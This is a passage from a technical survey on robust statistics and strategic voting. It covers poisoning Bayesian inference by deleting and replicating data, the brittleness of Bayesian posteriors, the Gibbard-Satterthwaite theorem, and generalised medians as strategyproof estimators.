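They prove that the posterior's average error is at most 104 times the error of the best available hypothesis, plus terms that shrink as data accumulate. They measure error by squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If about 2 per cent of the data lie far outside the model, the bound exceeds this maximum of 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound therefore shows how error grows with corruption, but not how much corruption the method tolerates in practice. The proof assumes independent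 observations, so it doesn't cover an adversary that inspects the sample before changing it.

### Estimating the corrupted fraction too

The methods so far do not report how much of the data is bad. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the corrupted fraction ε together with the model, without describing the false data at all. They multiply the model's density p by 1 − ε, so that it has to account for only part of the data, and use a loss built from p raised to a power γ. When the model's other parameters are held fixed, the loss is smallest at

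ε = 1 − S/C

where S is the average of p^γ over the actual data and C is what that average would be if all the data were honest. Reports in places where the model expects few make S smaller than C, and the shortfall measures their share.

This works only if the false reports are somewhere honest ones are rare. In the running example, with γ = 0.5, the formula behaves as follows when a tenth of a large sample is false and the honest distribution is known:

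| Position of the false reports | Estimated corrupted fraction |
|---|---|
| 350 | 10% |
| 72 | 6.3% |
| 65 | 3.0% |
| 60 | 0.5% |

False reports at 60 have little effect because honest reports are common there. Fujisawa and colleagues call this "tail overlap" and show that it also controls the bias in the model's other parameters. When the overlap is small, so is the bias, even if much of the data is false.

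In the straight-line experiment, the false responses were too high by 6 times the noise level, so they overlapped little with the genuine ones. With 40 per cent of the data corrupted, the estimated corruption averaged 39.9 per cent and the prediction error stayed close to 1. On clean data the estimate was still 3.5 per cent, and 6.1 per cent in another experiment, so a small estimate does not prove tampering.

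The method also ranks observations by how often the posterior marks them as suspect. Fujisawa and colleagues tested this on three real datasets after shifting a fifth of the training responses by about 6 standard deviations. On two of them, removing the suspect observations and refitting an ordinary model worked almost as well as removing exactly the altered ones. On the third, which contained California house prices, the average error fell but varied greatly between test splits, and the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

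### Deleting and repeating genuine reports

An adversary can also corrupt a dataset without inventing a single value. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, designed an attack that only removes genuine observations or repeats them. Each observation gets a whole-number weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone and 2 if it appears twice. The victim then computes

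posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × the product of p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

The attacker chooses a target posterior and looks for weights that bring the victim's posterior as close to it as possible. To avoid detection, the attacker limits the total number of deletions and extra copies, and how many times any observation may appear.

To find the best changes, the attacker compares how well each observation fits the victim's current posterior and the target. Repeating an observation that fits the target better than the current posterior moves the posterior towards the target, and so does deleting one that fits the target worse. The attacker makes a few such changes, recomputes the posterior and compares again. The attacker needs only random samples from the two posteriors, so the attack works on models with no exact formula for the posterior.

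Carreau and colleagues tried the attack on 404 records of house prices in Boston. Thirty changes, about 7 per cent of the data, reduced the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8. The estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed, because the attacker's target kept it the same. The attacker chose similar records when it assumed a different prior from the victim's, so it may not need to know the victim's prior.

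A second test used a randomised trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico. With the original data, the estimated average effect of the loans on profit was −4.71, with a 95 per cent interval that just included zero. After 20 deletions and repetitions, equal to 0.12 per cent of the data, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. The altered result would give a policymaker a reason to expand the programme that the original result did not.

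Outlier screening can miss an attacker who only deletes and repeats honest reports, because every remaining value is genuine and the deleted ones can't be examined. Suppose an attacker deletes the ten lowest of a hundred honest reports and repeats the ten highest. The mean rises by about 3.5, or three and a half standard errors, yet a typical screening rule removes nothing. The median rises by about 2.5, exactly as much as if the attacker had replaced the ten lowest reports with ten reports of 350. Limiting each report's influence, as the median does, therefore caps the damage, though it doesn't reveal the attack.

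Screening may still make some attacks harder. If the two groups in the Mexican trial were about equal in size, the 20 altered records must have differed from their group's average profit by about 4,500 on average, far more than the typical spread. A rule that removed such records would have left the attacker fewer extreme values to exploit. It would also have removed genuine large profits and losses, which affect the average that the trial was designed to measure.

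Removing duplicates is another obvious defence, but Carreau and colleagues point out that real datasets often contain genuine duplicates, and that an attacker can rely on deletions alone, which are much harder to detect.

### When nearly identical models disagree

Bayesian conclusions can also change completely when the data stay fixed and the model changes slightly. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) proves this for quantities that vary continuously. The result covers almost any standard model and prior, and any quantity to estimate, when each distribution in the model may change by a total variation distance of at most α, however small α is. If the measurements are precise enough, one permitted change moves the posterior estimate to the top of the range that the prior allowed, and another moves it to the bottom. This holds for any number of observations,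 whatever their values.

One of their examples estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation very close to 0.5. In the original model, the mean is near 0 when a parameter θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. With a flat prior on θ, the posterior estimate is 0.5.

The altered model has a narrow gap around 0.5, where the density is a billion times lower unless θ is at least 0.999. The gap is so narrow that the two models give nearly the same probability to every event. But the observation falls inside it, and only values of θ of at least 0.999 explain it well. These values have a prior probability of one in a thousand but posterior odds of more than a thousand to one in their favour, so the estimate is now close to 1.

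Total variation depends on the difference between the probabilities that two models assign to an event, but Bayes' rule uses the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the observed data. When both probabilities are tiny, their ratio can be enormous even though their difference is negligible. The theorem also holds for the Prokhorov metric, under which two distributions are close even if one is a slightly shifted copy of the other. A related theorem covers models that agree on a finite list of averages, such as the mean and variance, however long the list is.

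Brittleness does not affect every problem. Owhadi and colleagues describe a bag of 102 coins, 101 of them fair and one that always lands heads. If someone draws a coin and gets heads in all ten tosses, the probability that it is the always-heads coin is 0.91. If the fair coins actually land heads only 49 per cent of the time, the right answer is 0.93. The answer barely changes because there are only a few possible outcomes, and none that matters is so improbable that a slight change to the model could increase its probability many times over.

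The obvious objection is that nobody would propose a model with a gap exactly where the observation later fell. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst model given the data, so rejecting such models means rejecting that kind of analysis. They also test whether a ban on models that make the data very improbable would help. In one example, every permitted model must give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. (This α is at least 1 and is not the distance above.) The highest possible posterior estimate is then

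1/(1 + 1/α²)

At α = 1 the posterior's upper limit equals the prior's, 0.5, but the data are equally probable under every model, so the Bayesian learns nothing from them. The limit rises to 0.8 at α = 2 and 0.99 at α = 10. If the factor α applies to each of n observations separately, α² becomes α²ⁿ. A tolerance of 1 per cent per observation (α = 1.01) gives an upper limit of 0.88 for a hundred observations and almost exactly 1 for a thousand.

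The theorem gives the full range of answers that a set of models permits. It does not show that Bayesian answers are usually wrong, and Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that this range is not the only way to measure robustness. But the theorem does show that closeness in total variation, the limit Huber contamination places on the adversary, is not enough to protect an ordinary posterior.

### Coarsened posteriors

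In 2019, Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a way to restore stability. Their coarsened posterior assumes only that the model produced data close to those observed, whereas an ordinary posterior assumes that it produced exactly those data. The statistician decides what counts as close. In the gap example, suppose the Bayesian conditions only on the observation being within 0.01 of 0.5. A gap 0.0001 wide covers half a per cent of that range, so the two models give the range almost the same probability, and the posterior estimate is about 0.5 under both.

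Changing the measure of closeness does not help if the Bayesian still conditions on the exact data. Owhadi and colleagues note that under several other measures, including Hellinger distance, the sensitivity of an ordinary posterior to small changes in the model still grows without limit as data accumulate. Coarsening avoids this by restricting how much the Bayesian can learn. When relative entropy (the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions) is the measure of closeness, the coarsened posterior is approximately an ordinary posterior with the likelihood raised to the power

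a/(a + n)

where a smaller a allows a larger mismatch between model and data. With a = 100, 10,000 reports count as much as 99 would in an ordinary posterior, and no amount of data counts for more than 100.

This approximation widens the posterior but does not move its centre. If a thousand of the 10,000 reports are 350 and the model is normal, the centre is still 80 and the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 1. This form of coarsening protects against small errors in the model but not against wild reports. Applying the same power to the posterior based on Huber's loss works better. Its centre is at 51.7 and its standard deviation rises from 0.12 to about 1.2, so the true value of 50 is well within the plausible range. The statistician still has to choose the value of a, which requires judging how wrong the model might be.

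## Strategic voting and the limits on preventing it

Robust estimators and posteriors limit the damage from false reports. Another approach is to choose a rule that gives people no reason to report falsely. Social choice theorists have studied this approach mainly for elections in which voters rank the candidates on their ballots. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, distinguishes a voter's ballot from their true ranking, because the two differ when the voter is strategic.

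Let f(P₁, …, Pₙ) be the winner when n voters submit the ballots P₁ to Pₙ. The rule f is strategyproof if no voter i with true ranking Pᵢ can ever find a false ballot Pᵢ′ such that, judging by Pᵢ, they prefer

f(P₁, …, Pᵢ′, …, Pₙ) to f(P₁, …, Pᵢ, …, Pₙ)

This must hold for every true ranking and for all possible ballots from the other voters, honest or not, and if it fails in even one case, the rule is manipulable.

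### A manipulation under the Borda count

With four candidates, the Borda count gives 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and 0 for each last. Suppose two voters rank the candidates A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. If all three vote honestly, A wins by 8 points to 7. The third voter can make B win by submitting B, C, D, A.

| Candidate | Points if the third voter is honest | Points if the third voter submits B, C, D, A |
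|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

The third voter had already given B the maximum of 3 points, so the only way to help B was to take points from A. The other two voters could likewise take points from B by submitting A, C, D, B. If all three voters lie, A and C tie on 6 points, although everyone's true ranking puts C third.

Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century Frenchman the method is named after, knew about the problem. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) quotes his reply that his method was "intended for only honest men".

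### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that the problem affects every reasonable voting rule. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved it in papers of 1973 and 1975. Their theorem is that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it meets these conditions:

- It always chooses exactly one winner and does not use chance.
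- Voters may have any ranking of the candidates.
- There are at least three candidates, and each of them wins for some set of ballots. This excludes a rule that always elects A, which is strategyproof only because the ballots make no difference.

A dictatorship is a rule under which one fixed voter's first choice always wins. It is strategyproof because the dictator gets their first choice by being honest and nobody else has any influence.

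Changing the form of the ballot doesn't avoid the theorem. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves a more general result that also covers systems where voters submit grades or points. Unless such a system is trivial or uses chance, it cannot guarantee every voter a ballot that is best however the others vote.

### Why the theorem holds

Shah, in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, gives a short proof for two voters. Assume that a rule is strategyproof and meets the conditions above.

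1. Suppose A wins, and some ballots then change without A falling below any candidate it used to beat on them. A must still win. Otherwise, changing the ballots one at a time would at some point switch the winner from A to another candidate, say B. If the new ballot ranks A above B, a voter with that true ranking would gain by submitting the old ballot. If the new ballot ranks B above A, so did the old one, and a voter with the old ranking would gain by submitting the new ballot.
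2. If every voter ranks A above B, then B cannot win. Some set of ballots elects A, so by step 1, A wins whenever everyone ranks it first. Suppose B won although everyone ranked A higher. Moving A to the top of every ballot would not put B below any candidate it used to beat, so B would still win. But A has to win, which is a contradiction.
3. Let voter 1 submit A, B and then the rest, and let voter 2 submit B, A and then the rest. By step 2, the winner is A or B. Suppose it is A, and voter 2 then moves A to the bottom. Both voters still rank B above all the remaining candidates, so the winner is still A or B. It cannot be B, because voter 2 would then have gained by the change. A therefore wins even though voter 2 ranks it last, and by step 1, A wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first. (If B had won at the start, the same argument would show that B wins whenever voter 2 ranks it first.)
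4. Apply step 3 to B and C. Either B wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first, or C wins whenever voter 2 ranks it first. The latter is impossible, because A and C would both have to win if voter 1 put A first and voter 2 put C first. Voter 1 can therefore also elect B and, by the same reasoning, every other candidate. Voter 1 is a dictator.

Step 4 needs a third candidate, which is why the theorem doesn't apply to elections with only two.

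In *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, Demuynck (2026) extends the result to any number of voters, following a 2001 proof by Arunava Sen. With three voters, if voters 1 and 2 always submit the same ballot, they act as one voter, so the two-voter result applies and there is a dictator. If the dictator is voter 3, Demuynck shows that voter 3 is still the dictator when the other two disagree.

If the dictator is the pair, then for any fixed ballot from voter 3, voters 1 and 2 face a two-voter rule, so one of them is its dictator. That dictator must be the same for every ballot voter 3 could cast, because otherwise voter 3 could gain by lying to give power to the one whose first choice voter 3 prefers. The same argument extends the result from three voters to four, and so on.

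*Trade-off between manipulability and dictatorial power* (Bonifacio, 2023) gives a proof that makes the conflict between influence and honesty easier to see. Every strategyproof rule that meets the theorem's conditions depends only on voters' first choices. Suppose that under such a rule, a voter whose first choice is losing could change the winner by submitting a different ballot. Some ranking with the same first choice puts the new winner above the old one, and a voter with that ranking would gain by lying, which contradicts strategyproofness. So no voter whose first choice loses can change the result alone. Bonifacio shows that among rules that never elect a candidate everyone ranks below another, only dictatorships have this property for every profile.

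The theorem also follows from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules for combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Nipkow (2026) gives a computer-checked version of that derivation in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*.

### How often, how much and at whose expense

The theorem guarantees only that some voter could gain by lying in some profile. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, gives an example in which three voters use plurality rule and ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. If the voters' first choices are A, B and C, then A wins, but a voter who ranks the candidates C, B, A can elect B by voting for B. With three candidates, someone can gain by lying in 36 of the 216 possible profiles, or one in six.

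*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) proves a general lower bound on how often a voting rule can be manipulated. Suppose a rule for three or more candidates differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a fraction ε of profiles. The probability that some voter can manipulate a random profile is then at least one divided by a polynomial in the number of voters, the number of candidates and 1/ε. Manipulable profiles therefore cannot become exponentially rare as the electorate grows, although they may become rare. The bound treats all profiles as equally likely, which Conitzer and Walsh consider unrealistic because real preferences have much more structure.

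Holliday and colleagues measured how much a single voter gains by voting strategically. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences but only partial information about the other ballots, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. The Borda count was highly manipulable even with this limited information. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, was much more resistant, although a voter who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot by manipulating it.

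Overall, the two least manipulable rules were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and a related rule called Split Cycle. When the networks' only information was who would win if everyone voted honestly, they achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the maximum possible gain under instant runoff, but gained almost nothing or lost under Minimax and Split Cycle.

The theorem also does not show that manipulation harms anyone else. Endriss gives a simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, in which 49 per cent of voters rank Bush first, 40 per cent rank Gore first, and 11 per cent rank Nader first, Gore second and Bush last. Bush wins under plurality rule. If Nader's supporters vote for Gore instead, Gore wins, and 51 per cent of voters prefer that result. In the Borda example, by contrast, the lie defeats a candidate whom two of the three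 voters prefer to the new winner.

Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, argue that democrats should not worry about manipulation. Conitzer and Walsh disagree. They point out that a widely liked candidate can lose simply because everyone expects them to, and that the votes then don't reflect how popular the candidate was. Manipulation also favours well-informed voters, and if everyone manipulates equally well, their effort is wasted.

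### Fewer candidates or fewer possible rankings

With two candidates, majority rule is strategyproof, because voters who vote for the candidate they like less can only help that candidate win. But if voters first choose the two finalists from a longer list, the whole procedure has more than two possible winners, so the theorem applies again.

A rule can also be strategyproof if voters' rankings are limited to certain kinds. For example, when preferences are single-peaked, selecting the median of voters' top choices is strategyproof. Conitzer and Walsh note that an organiser cannot make preferences fit such a pattern. Rejecting ballots that don't fit would only force some voters to lie.

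### Leaving the choice partly to chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that use the ballots to set each candidate's probability of winning. He called such a rule strategyproof if lying can never raise a voter's expected utility, whatever values the voter attaches to the candidates. He gave two simple examples:

- Draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. In the Borda example, A would win with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3.
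- Draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the Borda example, A would win with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6, although every voter ranks C below both A and B.

Gibbard called these schemes unattractive, but proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of similar schemes. Each scheme in the mixture either depends on only one voter's ballot or has only two possible winners. If there are at least three candidates and the rule must never elect someone whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate, it has to choose a voter at random as dictator and elect that voter's first choice.

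Choosing a dictator at random can leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates A, C, B and another ranks them B, C, A. Both value their first choice at 1, C at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Choosing one of them at random as dictator gives each voter an expected value of 0.5, while electing C would give both 0.9. Gibbard proved that ordinary dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that always avoid this kind of loss.

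Allowing joint winners does little to prevent strategic voting. Endriss describes a theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz about voting rules under which any candidate can be the sole winner. It considers optimists, who judge a set of winners by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. If there are at least three candidates and lying never helps either kind of voter, there must be one particular voter whose first choice is always among the winners.

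### Making manipulation hard to compute

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a manipulable rule might be safe in practice if finding a successful lie took too much computation. Finding one takes very little computation under the Borda count. Conitzer and Walsh describe a method in which the manipulator puts their preferred candidate first, then fills each remaining place with any candidate who would not overtake the preferred one.

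In the Borda example, the other two ballots give A 6 points, B 4, C 2 and D 0. The third voter puts B first, which brings B to 7. Ranking A second would bring A to 8, and ranking A third would tie A with B at 7, so the voter puts C second, D third and A last.

Under instant runoff, finding a strategic ballot that works is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But this result concerns the hardest cases with many candidates. With three candidates, a voter has only six possible ballots to try. One known method takes time proportional to at most 1.62ᵐ for m candidates. For ten candidates that factor is about 124, compared with 3.6 million possible ballots. Toby Walsh found that this method was often quick even with hundreds of candidates.

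Holliday and colleagues' networks also learned to gain by voting strategically under Nanson's rule, another rule that is NP-hard to manipulate, in two of the three kinds of election simulated. The difficulty of computing a manipulation is therefore weak protection against strategic voting, especially for a small committee.

### Voters who do not know the other ballots

The third voter in the Borda example needed some idea of how the others would vote, because the same lie can backfire against different ballots. A weaker requirement is that honest voting be best on average, given what a voter believes about the other ballots. This must hold for any values consistent with the voter's ranking that the voter might assign to the candidates.

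Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen studied this requirement in 2004 for voters who believe that other voters' rankings are drawn independently from a known distribution. Halpern, Li and Procaccia summarise the results as mostly negative in *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*. For a large set of distributions, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite conclusion still holds. Many rules satisfy the weaker requirement if all rankings are equally likely, but a slight change to the probabilities can restore the impossibility.

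Halpern and colleagues argue that independent draws are also a poor model of what voters believe. In a large election, a voter who assumed independent draws would be almost certain of each candidate's share, whereas real voters may think a share could be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent. Voters may also treat their own ranking as evidence of what others think.

The Mallows model can represent beliefs of this kind. It assumes there is one true ranking. Each pair of candidates that a voter puts in the wrong order multiplies the probability of that voter's ranking by a number φ between 0 and 1. If the true ranking is A, B, C and φ = 0.5, a voter has that exact ranking with probability 0.38 and the reverse with probability 0.05. Halpern and colleagues considered voters who are sure their own ranking is the true one, and voters who treat their own ranking only as evidence of the true one.

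They proved that under plurality rule, voting honestly is best on average for both kinds of voter. Suppose a voter whose favourite is A considers voting for B. The switch could help if B is in a close race with another candidate, but it could hurt if A is. For every set of vote totals in which B is in such a race, there is a matching set with A's and B's totals swapped. The voter thinks the set that favours A is at least as likely, and also has more to lose when A is defeated than to gain when B wins.

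The Borda count fails this test with as few as two voters. Suppose one voter is sure that the true ranking of three candidates is A, B, C, and believes that the other voter follows the Mallows model with φ = 0.5. With random tie-breaking, an honest ballot gives A a 78 per cent chance of winning. Submitting A, C, B raises this to 84 per cent by taking a point from B, A's most likely rival.

Halpern and colleagues proved that every other rule that gives fixed points for each place also fails with three candidates and enough voters, if φ is at most 0.988. They have not ruled out that some rule of a different type does as well as plurality.

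Plurality's advantage depends on voters not knowing too much. A Nader supporter who has seen the polls no longer believes that Nader is at least as likely as Gore to be in a close race with Bush, so the proof does not apply. Holliday and colleagues likewise found plurality highly manipulable when the networks received each candidate's number of first-place votes.

### Comparison with the limits on robust estimation

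The impossibility results of robust statistics have a different cause. Both the unavoidable error of 1.4 in the running example and the one-half limit on the breakdown point arise because corruption can make the data look the same under two different true values. These results don't depend on what the adversary wants, and they would still hold if accidents produced the same false reports. Verified reports could supply the missing information.

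The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by contrast, involves no true value to estimate, and voters know their own preferences exactly. The difficulty arises because they want different winners. If all three voters in the Borda example ranked A first, honest ballots would elect A and nobody would have a reason to lie.

Strategic voting is impossible to prevent only when voters with conflicting aims can influence a choice among three or more outcomes. As with corrupted data, a false ballot can look the same as an honest one, since a voter who really ranks A last might also submit B, C, D, A. But this is also true with two candidates, where majority rule is strategyproof, so it does not by itself make prevention impossible.

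The statistical argument gives the size of the unavoidable error in an estimate, which shrinks towards zero as the corrupted fraction does. The theorem has no such fraction and applies even if only one voter in a million is willing to lie, but it puts no lower limit on that voter's gain.

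## The median as both a resistant estimator and a strategyproof rule

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem allows voters to rank the options in any order. When the options are amounts, such as tax rates or temperatures, many of those rankings are implausible. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of a politician who ranks an income tax rate of 20 per cent first, 70 per cent second and 40 per cent third. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied what happens when no voter has a ranking like this.

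Preferences are single-peaked if each person has one best value, or peak, and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. The definition doesn't restrict how a person ranks outcomes on opposite sides of the peak. Someone whose ideal temperature is 20 degrees must prefer 22 to 25, but may prefer 25 to 19 or 19 to 25. If everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the theorem's conclusion no longer holds, because the median is strategyproof and has no dictator.

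### Why exaggerating does not move the median

Suppose an odd number of people each report a number, and the outcome is the median, m. Someone whose peak is above m wants a higher outcome, but any report of m or more leaves the outcome at m. A report below m either has no effect or lowers the outcome, moving it further from her peak. The same argument in reverse applies to anyone whose peak is below m, and someone whose peak is m already has her best outcome.

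With true values of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, for example, the median is 30. If the person at 40 reports 70, the median stays at 30. If she reports 5, it falls to 20.

A coalition can't gain either. It can raise the median only if a member whose peak is at or below the median reports a number above it, and that member would be worse off.

Caragiannis and colleagues point out that the usual median for an even number of reports, the average of the middle two, is not strategyproof. If the true values are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the median is 25. The person at 30 can report 40 instead, which makes the middle two reports 20 and 40 and the outcome 30. Always choosing the lower of the middle two reports, or always the higher, removes this opportunity.

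With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median also beats every other value in a head-to-head majority vote. Galton (1907) gave this reason for using the median, before anyone had proved that voters cannot gain by lying. *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation* (Levy and Peart, 2002) reprints two of his articles as a discussion of the link between voting and robust estimation.

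### Why trimming is not enough

A trimmed mean also limits the effect of extreme reports, but people can still gain by exaggerating. With reports of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, dropping the highest and lowest leaves 20, 30 and 40, so the outcome is 30. If the person who wants 40 reports 70 instead, the rule averages 20, 30 and 70, and the outcome is 40.

Even a report that the rule discards can change the outcome. If the same person reports 1,000, the rule drops that number instead of the 90, and the outcome rises to 46.7. Reporting a million would do the same. Trimming therefore limits how far one liar can move the outcome, but that limit may be well beyond the outcome she wanted.

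### Moulin's theorem and phantoms

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1980 which rules are strategyproof for single-peaked preferences. Caragiannis and colleagues restate his theorem for estimators that meet two further conditions. An anonymous estimator ignores who submitted which report. A range-respecting estimator never gives an answer below the lowest report or above the highest. For n reports, the strategyproof estimators that meet both conditions are exactly the generalised medians:

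median(x₁, …, xₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the reports and α₁ to αₙ₋₁ are the phantoms, extra values that the designer fixes before seeing any reports. A phantom may lie at plus or minus infinity or, if reports must fall on a limited scale, at either end of that scale. The reports and phantoms together make 2n − 1 values, which is an odd number, so the middle value is unique whether n is odd or even.

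The table shows some of the possibilities for reports of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Phantoms | Resulting rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | Ordinary median | 30 |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | Second-highest report | 40 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | Highest report | 90 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, unless all reports are on one side of it, then the nearest report | 50 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | Median with evenly spaced phantoms | 40 |

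The first three rules choose an order statistic, the report at a fixed position in the sorted list. To get the ith lowest report, the designer puts n − i phantoms at the bottom of the scale and i − 1 at the top. Phantoms between the two ends can represent an outside interest. For a thermostat, Caragiannis and colleagues suggest that they could stand for society's concern about energy use.

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, explain where the phantoms come from. The argument runs roughly as follows for a strategyproof rule on a limited scale:

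1. Suppose the outcome is y and one person's peak, x, is below it. No report of hers can produce an outcome below y. She would certainly prefer one between x and y. She might also prefer one below x, since single-peaked preferences allow either order for outcomes on opposite sides of the peak.
2. Suppose she instead reports x′, which is also below y, and the outcome rises. A person whose true peak is x′ could then gain by reporting x. The outcome must therefore stay at y. Any report below the outcome can move anywhere else below it without effect, and the same is true above the outcome.
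3. Move every report below the outcome to the bottom of the scale and every report above it to the top. If the rule is anonymous, only the number of reports at each end matters. Let aₖ be the outcome when k reports are at the top and the rest are at the bottom. The values a₀ to aₙ determine the whole rule, and they are its phantoms.
4. This gives n + 1 phantoms. If the rule respects the range of the reports, a₀ is the bottom of the scale and aₙ is the top. These two cancel out in the median, which leaves n − 1.

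### What happens to averages when people exaggerate

Phantoms also describe the outcome of rules that are not strategyproof. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) studies strong equilibria among an odd number of voters who may report any number from 0 to 1. In a strong equilibrium, no group of voters can change its reports in a way that benefits all its members.

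In a strong equilibrium, voters exaggerate as much as they can under the mean and under every trimmed mean that averages more than one report. Voters with peaks below the outcome report 0, and those with peaks above it report 1. The outcome equals a generalised median of the true peaks. The table gives the phantoms for five voters, and the outcomes when their peaks are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85.

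| Rule | Equivalent phantoms | Outcome if all are honest | Outcome in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

More trimming brings the equilibrium outcome closer to the median peak, or at least no further from it. But the reports stay extreme until trimming leaves only the median.

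Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students in groups of five. Each student had a different starting point from 1 to 100 and earned more the closer the group's outcome was to it. Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most reports were at one end of the scale, and the outcomes behaved like a weighted average of the equilibrium prediction (77 per cent) and the honest outcome (23 per cent). Students exaggerated somewhat less under the trimmed mean than under the plain mean, although the theory predicts no difference. Reports were much less extreme under the median.

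Trimming seems to have had a larger effect on professional judges. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analysed 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which judges score each run out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season, the result was the mean of five scores. Since then, panels have had six or seven judges and have dropped the highest and lowest scores. Before the change, judges scored athletes from their own country 0.43 points higher than the other judges did in men's events and 0.58 points higher in women's. Afterwards, they scored them 0.10 points lower in men's events and 0.21 points higher in women's, and the remaining bias was mostly not statistically significant.

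A judge who only wanted to help a compatriot would still have given the highest possible score, as Krumer and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that concern for reputation deterred judges from doing so, because the published results mark the discarded scores. The students had no careers at stake and did not know who was in their group. Reputation may not be the whole explanation, since an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores was introduced soon after trimming. Either way, the judges' improvement does not show that a trimmed mean is strategyproof.

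### Estimating a mean from people who want to move it

Caragiannis and colleagues apply Moulin's theorem to a statistical problem. People's values are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and the statistician wants to estimate its mean. Each person wants the estimate to be close to their own value. Caragiannis and colleagues ask which strategyproof estimator has the smallest mean squared error.

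When a distribution is symmetric, its mean and median coincide, and order statistics nearer the middle are never worse estimates of that centre than those further out. If n is odd and the distribution's shape is known but its centre is not, no generalised median has a smaller worst-case error than the ordinary median.

If n is even, one phantom can improve on the median. The designer puts half of the other n − 2 phantoms at each end of the scale and the last one at any value α. The estimate is then α if α lies between the middle two reports, and otherwise whichever of the two is closer to α. This is at least as accurate as always choosing the lower or always choosing the higher, however poor a guess α is. Suppose the true mean is at or above α. The estimate differs from the lower middle report only when that report is below α, and then the estimate is closer to the true mean. If the true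 mean is below α, the same argument applies to the higher middle report. By symmetry, the two middle reports have the same mean squared error, so the estimate's error is no larger than that of either.

The gain is small in large samples. With a hundred honest reports and a standard deviation of 10, the middle two reports are typically about 0.25 apart. Using more phantoms at finite values helps if the true mean is close to them and hurts if it is far away.

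Asymmetric distributions change the answer much more. When all values lie between 0 and 1, the median's worst case is half of them at 0 and half at 1. The true mean is then 0.5, but the median is always 0 or 1, so its squared error is 1/4 however many reports there are.

Evenly spaced phantoms solve that particular problem, because the estimate is then the share of reports at 1. Jennings and colleagues show that this is the only strategyproof rule with that property for every number of voters. But no generalised median can reduce the worst-case squared error below 1/16 in large samples. The following argument shows why:

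- Take the same reports, half at 0 and half at 1, and call the estimate y. Suppose y is at least 0.5.
- Move the reports at 1 down to y. They have not crossed the estimate, so it remains y.
- The true mean is now y/2. The estimate therefore misses by y/2, which is at least 1/4, and the squared error is at least 1/16.
- If y is below 0.5, moving the reports at 0 up to y has the same effect in the other direction.

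Caragiannis and colleagues prove that evenly spaced phantoms reach this limit. In general, if G(x) is the fraction of phantoms at or below x, the worst-case squared error in large samples is R², where R is the largest value that either of these expressions takes for any x between 0 and 1:

x(1 − G(x)) and (1 − x)G(x)

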